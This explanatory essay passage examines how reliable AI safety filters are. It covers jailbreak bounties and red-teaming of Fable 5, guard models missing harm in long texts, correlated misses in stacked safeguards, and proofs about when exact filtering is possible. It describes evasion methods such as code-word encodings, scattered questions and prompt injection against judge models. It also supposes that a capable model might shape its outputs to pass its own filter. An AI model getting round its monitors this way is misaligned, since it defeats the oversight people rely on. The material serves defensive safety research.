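| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with a very similar filter | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single simple task |
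| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual filter |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final filter | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with a very similar filter | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | One working Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks |
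| 10a Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with a very similar filter | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |

None of these testers had found a universal jailbreak by launch, though the British institute was still working on one. It cautioned that its testing had been rushed and that the hours it needed don't show how this filter compares with others.

The bounty results probably overstate the filter's robustness somewhat, for reasons Anthropic itself gives. Participants couldn't connect their own programs directly to the model, so they couldn't automate much. They also couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked, which real attackers can do. And the public bounty, which drew nearly all the attempts, used a different model with its own probe, so its results may not carry over, just as a crash test with one truck may not show how a rail would hold against another.

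Anthropic expected the filter to last "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but didn't claim it was unbreakable. The company's stated aim was to make jailbreaks slow and difficult enough for staff to notice and stop them before anyone used them on a large scale. Unlike a factory rail, which has to hold by itself, the filter also has to give people time to respond.

### Withdrawal and return

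The first public claim of a jailbreak came shortly after the release. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. It also said that Pliny had overcome the model's tendency to refuse, and that the classifiers are a separate system. The word "separate" fits the second stage better than the first, since the first-stage probe works on the model's own activations.

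A more consequential report came from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When the US government learned of this, it placed export controls on both models on 12 June, three days after their release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

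Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. By this account, the filter failed to block something it was set to block, but the failure gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had set the filter to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it considered the Amazon result to be within that margin.

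Within three weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also raised more false alarms in routine programming. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return to the public the next day. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new filters and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is favourable evidence from a body that doesn't sell AI models, but it was reported by Anthropic and includes no figures.

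Both disputes were partly about what the filter was for. A crash laboratory can determine whether a rail failed by measuring how far the truck intruded, but whether a filter failed depends on which outputs count as harmful. Anthropic published its detailed list of what the cyber classifiers should block only after the withdrawal, along with a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It has since updated its biology safeguards as well, and according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, they now let through many harmless requests that the launch version blocked.

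The next model, Fable 5.1, came out in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it states that the company has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for this model or for Fable 5. This is a narrower claim than having found no universal jailbreak. The document's example of critical severity is a jailbreak that is universal, easy to find, easy to turn into an attack, and effective on a model that would be very useful to an attacker.

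The new filter flagged every harmful example in Anthropic's fixed test set. Fable 5.1 did about as well as Fable 5 against the automated attacker, which could make 400 calls to the model and backtrack whenever the filter blocked it. The outside firm 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon.

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying and never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it did get one, but a weaker second model had supplied the critical parts. Anthropic concluded from the transcripts that its policy allows the requests its own model had answered. If so, the filter didn't misclassify anything, and Trajectory Labs got around it by using the second model, as a truck can drive around the end of a barrier.

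### Texts longer than the tests

A steel rail can fail when a vehicle differs from the ones in the crash test, and learned filters have a similar weakness. Developers train and test most of them on short texts. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 openly available guard models, or versions of them, on longer texts. They placed short passages labeled safe or unsafe inside neutral text from Wikipedia, at total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words.

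The share of unsafe passages that the filters caught fell by 50 percentage points on average between the shortest and the longest texts. Their success at passing safe text hardly changed, with an average drop of about one point. The filters didn't become erratic in general. They mostly stopped noticing harm. Some models suffered far more than others:

| Guard model | Unsafe passages caught at 256 words | At 4,096 words | At 32,768 words |
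|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |

PolyGuard performed best on short text but caught only half of the unsafe passages at full length, where GPT-OSS-SafeGuard caught many more. A buyer who compared the two only on short text would have chosen the worse one for long documents.

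To test whether length alone caused the drop in detection, Chen and colleagues filled the long texts with copies of the unsafe passage instead of neutral material. Detection fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, compared with a fall from 76.0% to 25.1% in the main test. Most of that larger loss therefore came from dilution, the shrinking share of unsafe text.

The researchers could follow this inside six of the models. When a language model calculates its answer, it gives each part of its input a weight, called attention. The unsafe passage got only a third to a fifth as much attention in the longest texts as in the shortest, and the models' preference for the verdict "unsafe" shrank with it. When the researchers showed the models only the unsafe passage, detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. Splitting a long text into pieces and checking each one also helped.

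Chen and colleagues did not test Anthropic's filters, which may well do better because Anthropic included long conversations in their training. But the published figures also cover only a limited range of conversation lengths. When Cunningham and colleagues compared probes and classifiers on stored attacks, they cut each conversation off at 20,000 tokens, and an agent can easily produce more than that in one task.

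An operator could refuse or split up texts longer than those the filter was tested on, much as a site manager can keep trucks off the floor if they are heavier than the barriers were tested for. Length is easy to measure, but most other differences between texts are not.

### A barrier that people search

An adaptive attacker deliberately looks for ways past the filter, whereas no one designed the Tesla Model 3 to slip under a guardrail. The attacker learns something about what the filter catches from each block, and can then change the text and try again.

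A filter also has far more cases to test than a rail. For a rail, a handful of measurements of the vehicle and its path cover most of what matters. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. Almost all of them are gibberish, but the meaningful ones are still far too many for any test to cover. A filter can therefore score very well on average on the texts that testers tried and still misclassify one they didn't.

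A low failure rate also protects less when attackers can easily make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The best filter in Anthropic's comparison had one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At that rate, a person who makes 1,000 attempts has a 0.5% chance of finding a vulnerability, and the chance that at least one of a thousand such people finds one is 99%.

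This is only a rough guide, because the rate is estimated from a single event and attempts aren't independent. A skilled attacker learns from each failure and should succeed more often than the formula predicts, while someone who repeats the same poor idea will succeed less often. A single steel rail, by contrast, would never have to face a million trucks. Each crash would be expensive and conspicuous, and a driver who got through would need another truck to do it again, whereas a successful prompt can be copied for free.

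In tests on Fable 5, one outside partner sent single harmful requests, some of them using 30 jailbreaks that were already public, and the model complied with none. The British institute's testers, who could develop their own attack, got answers to single harmful questions within hours. The two teams used different questions, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they fit the general pattern that a filter does much better against a fixed list of attacks than against a person who can develop new ones.

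Defenders can adapt too, and faster than road engineers can. Anthropic took less than three weeks to train and release a classifier against the Amazon technique, whereas the American programme to adapt road barriers to electric vehicles runs until 2028. Anthropic also keeps 30 days of traffic from its strongest models, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. These measures make searching for a working attack slower and riskier, but they don't rule out that one exists. The 99% figure for the new classifier applies to one known technique.

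*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reached a similar view of controls on running AI models in general. The technology needed for fifteen of the twenty kinds of control Ansari examined was already in commercial use. But he judged that this readiness holds only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. The first condition matters because the filter constrains Anthropic's customers but not Anthropic itself. Mythos 5, for example, is the same model as Fable 5 with some of the filters lifted.

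### The need to recognise

A learned filter lacks the steel rail's first advantage, which was that it didn't need to recognise danger. Part of the filter does behave like a barrier. Once the score crosses the threshold, ordinary software stops the text, and neither the user nor the model can persuade it to do otherwise. But that software acts only on the score, so harmful text that scores too low passes through unimpeded, whereas even an overloaded rail slows a truck somewhat.

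A light curtain only has to sense an object, but a learned filter has to separate requests to repair a software flaw from requests to exploit it, which can use nearly the same words. Developers can make this task easier by filtering for a topic instead of a harm. The probe in Fable 5.1 flags anything related to cybersecurity, and at launch Fable 5 handed most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model. A topic is easier to recognise than an intention, and an attacker has to hide the subject of a request as well as its purpose. However, these broader filters also affect legitimate work by biologists and programmers.

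A factory rail can stop everything, because no truck is supposed to cross it. Almost everything a language model writes is supposed to get through, so an output filter has to recognise what to block. Even a filter that blocked all of biology would have to recognise biology in every language, however it was disguised.

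## How far does a filter depend on the model it guards?

A steel rail and a truck's brakes share almost no causes of failure. A wet floor lengthens the truck's stopping distance but doesn't weaken the steel, so the rail is still at full strength when the brakes fail. A learned filter is partly separate from the model it guards, because it runs as its own program and the model can't switch it off. But the two may have learned from the same text, so a disguised request that the model answers may get past the filter too. If that happens often, the filter will fail mainly when the model has already failed, which is when people need it.

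In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss robots controlled by large models. They say an independent guardrail should share no parameters, training objectives or optimisation procedures with the model it monitors, and as little training data as possible. They concede that this is hard to ensure when the guardrail is itself a large general-purpose model, because models from different companies can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods.

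### Five routes of dependence

Developers can build a filter from a model closely related to the one it guards. Cunningham and colleagues guarded Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with classifiers trained mostly from versions of Claude Haiku, a smaller model in the same family. If the related models were trained on much the same text, they may well misinterpret the same code words. A filter can also become tuned to one model's answers through its training examples. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that Llama Guard was trained on answers from Llama models, and a rival, Aegis-Guard, on answers from Mistral models. The accuracy of guard models varied considerably depending on which model wrote the answer, and guards trained on answers from a wider range of models did better. Replacing the guarded model may therefore make an unchanged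 filter less accurate.

A probe depends on the guarded model more directly, because it calculates its score from the model's own activations. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) presents this as an advantage, because an outside filter uses only the prompt and the answer, which the attacker also sees, whereas the attacker can't observe the activations. On one of two benchmarks, their probe for a Llama model did better than Llama Guard 3, which is more than 600 times larger. However, they used only the undisguised prompts from the dataset with disguised attacks, so they did not test whether an attacker could get round the probe. They also tried only one model and acknowledge that a probe may inherit the biases of the model it guards. A jailbreak that gets the model to process a dangerous request as a harmless one might change the activations that the probe measures.

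A less obvious dependence comes from the filter's threshold, which operators usually set by running the filter on ordinary traffic and choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms. Anthropic set two of its filters to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and both refused a smaller share of Anthropic's own traffic. The difference in refusal rates can be much larger. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set a probe to block 1% of a general collection of instructions, and it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark.

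A change in the guarded model can have the same effect. Suppose the scores of harmless answers follow a bell curve, and the operator sets the threshold to flag one in 1,000 of them, about 3.1 standard deviations above the average. If a new version of the model writes equally harmless answers that score one standard deviation higher, the filter will flag about 18 in 1,000. If the new answers score lower, false alarms almost disappear, but harmful answers may also score lower and pass under the threshold.

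Some filters are general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges. A judge receives its instructions and the text under review in the same form, so the text can contain instructions of its own, such as a note that a supervisor has already approved the action. This is prompt injection aimed at the filter instead of the guarded model. Steel rails and rule filters don't have this weakness because they don't follow instructions in the text. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) showed that accompanying text can sway a judge, though it did not test prompt injection against one. One judge, a DeepSeek model, let through 7 of 87 dangerous actions when it saw only the action, and none when it also saw a short human-written description. On a larger set of actions, the description made almost no difference. These descriptions were honest and often named the threat, but a dishonest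 one could presumably push the verdict the other way.

The guarded model may also be able to produce outputs that its filter can't decode. Filters are usually smaller than the models they guard, because operators want them to be cheap. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". Other attackers scattered a forbidden question across a piece of computer code, had the model reassemble it, and asked for an answer with brackets between the letters. A model may be capable enough to use such an encoding when its weaker filter can't decode it. Anthropic's exchange classifier reduces this problem because it checks outputs alongside the conversation, which often contains the key to the encoding. A sufficiently capable model might also tailor its outputs to pass its filter without any user asking it to.

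### The joint miss rate

Developers stack safeguards because they expect the miss rates to multiply. If two layers each miss 10% of forbidden cases, together they should miss 1%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that miss rates multiply only if the layers fail independently, and argues that everyone recommends layers but "nobody says what a layer is worth".

For two layers that examine the same cases, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact joint miss rate:

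P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the separate miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If ρ is 0, the layers miss cases independently, and multiplying their miss rates gives the rate at which both miss. If ρ is 1, they miss the same cases. If ρ is negative, each layer is better at catching the cases the other misses.

The guarded model's own tendency to refuse can count as one of the layers. If the model accepts 10% of forbidden requests and the filter alone would let 10% through, then 1% get past both when their failures are uncorrelated (ρ = 0). With ρ = 0.5, 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% get past both, more than five times as many, but the filter still stops nearly half of the requests that the model would have accepted. Alotaibi and Ahmed make the same point about safeguards in general. They say that correlation reduces what a second layer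 adds, but that the layer is worthless only if it catches nothing the other one missed.

### Two judges, or a rule and a judge

Yang measured these quantities for safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before software carries them out. The test used 1,119 written examples of actions, such as commands and file changes, and a correct safeguard would block 560 of them. The rule filter consisted of 174 hand-written text patterns. The judges were four language models, three from Anthropic and one recorded as GPT-5.5.

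| Pair | Missed by each alone | Predicted joint miss rate | Measured joint miss rate | ρ from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 0.43 |
| Rule filter and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | −0.02 |

Each of the two judges missed 59 dangerous actions. If their misses had been independent, both judges would have missed about 6 of the same actions, but they both missed 29. So when one judge missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time. The rule filter was less accurate on its own than either judge, but it caught 52 of the 59 actions missed by the judge paired with it.

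To compare stacks whose layers differ in accuracy, Yang calculates a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of fully independent layers that would produce the measured joint miss rate:

n = ln P / ln g

P is the joint miss rate, and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. For the two judges, n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of a layer. For the rule filter and the judge, g is 0.119 and n is about 2.1. If two equally accurate layers missed exactly the same cases, n would be 1. If their accuracy differed, the lowest possible n would be somewhat higher, so Yang reports that minimum beside each result.

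A judge could also refer an action to a human, which counts as a catch only if somebody is there to review it. Under the stricter rule, which counts referrals as misses, every pair of judges was worth between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, and all four together were worth only 1.65. The rule filter paired with any one judge was worth 1.9 to 2.1 layers. Using judges from different companies helped little. When Yang added the DeepSeek judge, its pairings with the other four were worth between 1.26 and 1.34 layers.

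A safeguard's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to its value in a stack. Yang tried an extra set of rules for cloud services, which cut the rule filter's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. With three judges in place, the extra rules stopped no additional actions, because the judges had already caught all the relevant cases.

The result for rules depends heavily on where the examples came from. Yang, who also built the rule filter, used three collections:

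| Collection | Actions | Relation to the rule filter | Dangerous actions the rules missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 300 | Used to tune the rules | 6.2% |
| Independent | 630 | Written later by the same project team, which then added rules for cases it had missed | 6.1% |
| External | 189 | Mainly cloud and infrastructure tasks that the rules were not written for | 52.9% |

The rule filter missed 53% of unfamiliar cases, even with no attacker involved. Its misses may be fairly independent of a judge's, but at that rate it would still catch less than half of what the judge lets through. On another team's collection of risky commands, every safeguard missed most cases, and when the rule filter was paired with another safeguard, their misses were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

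Yang does not claim that rules and judges are independent. The study detected no correlation between them, but its formal tests could not rule one out. More importantly, nobody was trying to evade the safeguards. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them and then try to fool the judge. People and language models wrote the examples as test cases, so the study shows how far the safeguards depend on one another, but not how far they depend on the agent they guard.

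### Why separate systems miss the same cases

Two judges could miss the same cases because they have learned the same blind spots, or because some cases are hard for everyone. Difficulty alone can produce many shared misses. Suppose 79% of dangerous actions are so obvious that no judge misses them, and each judge independently misses half of the remaining 21%. Each judge then misses 10.5% of all dangerous actions, and both miss 0.21 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 5.3%. The judges in this invented example share no blind spots, yet their joint miss rate is close to the 5.2% that Yang measured.

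Yang tried to estimate how much of the overlap came from the difficulty of the cases by counting how many of the other safeguards missed each one. The estimate ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which safeguards Yang included and whether referrals counted as misses. The data can't show which estimate is right, and the rest of the overlap doesn't prove that the models share a flaw.

Engineers met the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. The method relies on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 versions that programmers at two universities had written from one specification. In a million tests, they found that the individual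 programs were extremely reliable, but that two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. Some supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed their work.

The result means that nobody can calculate the reliability of the group from the reliability of its members, though extra versions may still be useful. Butler and Finelli add, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments can't justify the assumption that versions fail independently where the required failure rate is extremely low. The two NASA researchers were writing about life-critical software, but even modest claims about filters need a lot of data. In Yang's internal collection, the rule filter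 and its partner judges had no joint misses in 129 dangerous cases, which is still compatible with a true joint miss rate of about 2%.

N-version programming may be coming back. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to generate many versions of a program now that language models make this easy. If one model writes all the versions, we have even less reason to expect their mistakes to be independent than we did with separate human teams.

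Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models shared more of their errors if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

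This matters for a filter because the guard and the guarded model are both likely to become more accurate over time. In the same study, models acting as judges tended to overrate weaker models, particularly those from their own company, because a judge that would give the same wrong answer marks it as correct. Buying the guard from a different company doesn't always avoid the problem. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

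However, exam questions are quite different from dangerous outputs. The 60% figure also measures how similar two models' mistakes are when both are wrong, not how often they err together, so it is not the ρ in the joint miss formula. Some of the agreement among accurate models may also come from questions whose official answer is wrong.

### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed did include an attacker. They used seven safeguards to protect two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, which has stronger safety training, and tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. They mainly targeted Vicuna because it was weak enough to give them enough successful attacks to analyse.

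They used two automated attacks that both took the installed safeguard into account. One evolved prompts over 30 generations by recombining sentences from a fixed pool, such as sentences that frame a request as fiction. In the other, a language model read the target's replies and reworded the request. The table shows the share of attempts on Vicuna that succeeded with each safeguard installed alone.

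| Safeguard | How it works | Recombined sentences | Reworded requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks unusual strings, without using a model | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Middle-layer probe | Scores the model's activations halfway through | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Early-layer probe | Scores activations near the start | 0.75 | 0.21 |
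| Refusal prompt | Adds standing instructions that encourage refusal | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Perturbation vote | Garbles some letters in several copies and takes a majority of the replies | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Guard model | A separate trained model checks prompt and answer | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The guard model let through only 3% of attempts that used recombined sentences. It let through 19% of reworded requests, hardly fewer than the 22% that succeeded with no safeguard. The rewording attack tried about 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the other attack, so its success can't be explained by a larger number of tries. Alotaibi and Ahmed think that the guard detected the recombined framing sentences as a jailbreak attempt, while the rewording made the request itself look harmless. A filter's miss rate therefore means little without a description of the attack used to measure it.

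They also checked whether pairs of safeguards failed on the same requests. For a baseline, they ran the recombining attack three times against the unprotected model and recorded which of the 100 requests succeeded each time. The correlation between two runs averaged 0.620, even though no safeguard was in place. For pairs of safeguards that excluded the guard model, the correlation ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. The highest value exceeded the baseline average by 0.026, while the three baseline correlations differed from each other by up to 0.094. The experiment therefore gave no evidence that any particular pair shared a weakness.

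Most of the correlation between safeguards seems to have come from the requests, some of which were easier to get answered than others regardless of the safeguard. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On Llama-2 the same adjustment removed only 34%, but the attack succeeded on so few requests there that the comparison with the baseline was unreliable.

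These correlations can't go directly into the joint miss formula, because the attacker wrote a different prompt for each safeguard, whereas all the safeguards in a deployed stack check the same prompt. When the researchers ran all the safeguards on the same 800 attack prompts, four of the seven blocked between 0 and 30 each. The failures of those four were almost perfectly correlated, but only because each one missed almost every prompt.

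When attacked together, six safeguards without the guard model let 57% of attempts through. The expected figure, based on the requests that had beaten each of the six separately, was 47%. The best of the six let 65% through on its own, so stacking helped, but less than half as much as the separate tests implied. All seven together let 2.3% through, compared with 3% for the guard model alone. The assembled stack also refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts, including some that no single safeguard had refused, because the layers affected one another.

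### A probe's two kinds of dependence

The same experiments are fairly direct evidence that a probe can depend on the model it guards. On Vicuna, the middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but only 30 of the 800 attack prompts, even though the attacker had developed most of those prompts without taking the probe into account. A prompt changed enough to get an answer from the model usually got past the probe as well.

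On Llama-2, the probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway. The set of successful attacks hardly changed when the researchers installed it, and the results with and without the probe had a correlation of 0.965. The token-anomaly filter, which uses no model, blocked only 295 prompts, but it was more useful because many of those would have succeeded. These figures come from a single run on one old and small model, so they show that a filter's usefulness can depend on the model it guards, but not how common this is.

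Anthropic's results at first seem to suggest the opposite. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with two separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores did with each other, even though all three had been trained on the same kind of examples. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair using the test data itself, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights worked almost as well when the probe was paired with a classifier.

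The two findings are compatible. A probe can depend heavily on the guarded model and still work well alongside another filter, because the two use different information. Anthropic's test compared filters with one another and did not measure how often they missed attacks that the model would also have answered. It also used stored attacks, so attackers could not adapt to the combination. To find out whether a probe adds protection, an operator would have to compare how often attacks succeed with and without it, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did.

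### The argument from shared failures

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the worry about correlated failures to AI safety as a whole. If ten techniques each failed 10% of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail at once in one of every ten billion cases. If their failures coincided perfectly, all ten would fail at once 10% of the time, and nine of them would add nothing. Companies that rely on many layers therefore need to know which conditions defeat several layers at once.

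Dung and Mai examine seven techniques for making models behave well and seven conditions that might undermine them, including sudden jumps in ability, a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and collusion between AI systems. They judge the cheapest and most established techniques vulnerable to most of these conditions. Training on human ratings is vulnerable to five and training on another model's ratings to six, with a large overlap. They attribute the overlap to a shared training process. Techniques that depart further from that process share fewer weaknesses, but cost more or produce less capable systems.

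There are good reasons not to apply this conclusion directly to filters. Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring and other safeguards that work after training, which they consider promising additions because they differ so much from the techniques studied. Their ratings are also judgements, not measurements, and they call the analysis exploratory. For one technique, in which people split hard tasks into easier ones to build up a model's abilities, they rule out deception and collusion as weaknesses in the summary table but allow in the text that both might occur.

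Two safeguards that share a weakness also won't necessarily fail together every time. In the invented example with 21% difficult actions, both judges did poorly on the same cases, but each still caught half of what the other missed. Yang's judges behaved much like this.

Dung and Mai's argument is more convincing for conditions that have not yet occurred. Yang could count joint misses because the test contained hundreds of dangerous actions of known kinds. If a new generation of models can write in ways that no existing filter can interpret, every filter in the stack may fail at once, and researchers could not have predicted this from the correlations they measured on older models.

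## Can any filter that reads text be exact?

Developers can lower a filter's miss rate with better training and more varied layers. Whether they can bring it to zero without also blocking harmless text depends on the rule the filter has to enforce. A perfect filter is easy to write for some rules and mathematically impossible for others, however capable the model inside it becomes.

### Guards, policies and exactness

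Amer and colleagues worked out in November 2026 when a filter that reads text can be exact. They represent the language model as a generator that takes a prompt u and a seed r, which fixes its random choices, and produces a finite string of symbols w. The generator is full if every finite string is a possible output for some prompt and seed. A policy is a set B of forbidden strings. A guard is a program F that reads the prompt and the output and always returns a verdict, either F(u, w) = 1 to block the output or F(u, w) = 0 to pass it.

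A guard is sound if it has no misses, permissive if it raises no false alarms, and exact if it is both. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, for any string and in a finite number of steps, whether the policy forbids it. The central theorem is that an exact guard exists for a full generator if and only if the policy is decidable.

An algorithm that decides the policy can itself serve as the guard, which proves one half of the claim. For the other half, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether a string w is forbidden. They try every combination of prompt and seed in a fixed order until the generator produces w, which must happen eventually because the generator is full. They then give the guard that prompt and w, and its verdict shows whether w is forbidden. An exact guard therefore yields an algorithm that decides the policy, so if no such algorithm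 can exist, neither can an exact guard.

For an undecidable policy, every guard misjudges infinitely many strings. If a guard misjudged only finitely many, the developer could make it exact by adding a list of exceptions. A guard that lets no forbidden string through therefore blocks infinitely many permitted ones. A guard that makes random choices and always reaches a verdict will still, on at least one output, be wrong with a probability of at least one half. These limits apply even if the guard is itself a language model.

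### Form, truth and behaviour

The theorem moves attention from the guard to the policy. Some policies that look alike fall on opposite sides of the boundary:

| What the policy forbids | Can a guard be exact? |
|---|---|
| Text containing a phrase from a fixed list | Yes |
| False statements of arithmetic that use only addition | Yes |
| False statements of arithmetic that use addition and multiplication | No |
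| Programs that perform a harmful action within a set number of steps | Yes |
| Programs that ever perform a harmful action | No |
| Messages that lead an idealised reader to a harmful action | No |

A guard for banned phrases reads the text once from left to right and can take some context into account, for instance by blocking "bomb" except where the next word is "disposal". Filtering out false statements is harder, because no algorithm can sort every statement of ordinary arithmetic into true and false. This follows from Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which implies that no algorithm can list all the true statements of arithmetic without also listing false ones.

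For programs, the obstacle is the halting problem. Suppose the policy forbids programs that ever delete a file. For any program P, we can write a second program that runs P without letting it touch any files, then deletes a file if P stops. The second program breaks the policy only if P stops, so an exact guard could determine whether any program stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that. If the policy forbids only deletions within the first 1,000 steps, the guard can run the program in isolation for 1,000 steps and check whether it deletes a file.

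The result about readers assumes an idealised reader that carries out any program it receives, without mistakes and with unlimited time and memory. A guard that could predict this reader's actions could also solve the halting problem. Amer and colleagues stress that this is not a theorem about persuasion. People get bored, misread and refuse, and the proof doesn't show whether a filter could predict what a message will lead them to do.

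### A filter that blocked every exact copy

A filter can perfectly enforce a rule about the form of text and still miss the harm the rule was meant to prevent. Language models memorise parts of their training text and sometimes repeat them, which can expose private information or infringe copyright. By 2022 GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, had an option to block suggestions that matched public code over a length of about 150 characters. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a stricter filter to test how much such a rule can protect.

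Whenever the model picked a token, their software checked whether the latest ten tokens matched a sequence on a list taken from the training text. If they did, the software set that token's probability to zero and the model picked another. The researchers stored the list as a Bloom filter because it takes far less memory than a complete list. A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a sequence, the software calculates several positions from it and sets the bits there to 1. To check a sequence, it calculates the positions the same way and sees whether all of those bits are 1. For a listed sequence they always are, so the filter has no misses. An unlisted sequence occasionally lands only on bits that other sequences have set, which causes a false alarm. A complete list would be exact because it would avoid these false alarms.

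The filter for about 800 gigabytes of text took up only 1.6 gigabytes, partly because it left out rare sequences, which models are less likely to memorise. Its guarantee therefore covers only the listed sequences.

The filter reduced copying considerably, but near copies still got through. When the filter blocked a token, the model sometimes produced a close substitute, such as "&" for "and", and continued with the memorised text. Copilot's own filter had the same weakness. It blocked a well-known function from the video game Quake when the researchers prompted for it directly, but Copilot reproduced the function when the prompt used French variable names. In tests without any filter, the researchers found up to twice as much memorised text when they counted near copies as well as exact ones.

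To catch near copies, a filter has to block anything sufficiently similar to the training text. Ippolito and colleagues used a standard similarity score to count such copies, but warned that it probably flags some harmless text and misses some real copying. A person can recognise a copied function even if its variables have been renamed, and a rule that tries to match this judgement has to take meaning into account.

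### Watching actions instead of text

A guard has to judge a program before it runs, while a monitor watches the program run and can stop it before its next action. Amer and colleagues describe a monitor's policy as a set of forbidden sequences of actions, where every continuation of a forbidden sequence is also forbidden. By the companion theorem, an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether any given sequence is forbidden.

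If the forbidden sequences are those that contain a deletion, anyone can identify them by reading through the actions. The monitor lets the program run until its next action is a deletion, and then stops it. This prevents every deletion and never stops a program that wasn't about to delete something, even though no guard can always tell from a program's text whether it will ever delete a file. Like a steel rail, the monitor works without any prediction of what will reach it.

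The result holds only if someone specifies the harmful actions as a definite list and the monitor can observe and stop every action. The theorem doesn't cover a program that can delete files by a route the monitor doesn't see. This kind of monitor can only stop actions, so it can't ensure that a program eventually does something useful, such as sounding an alarm.

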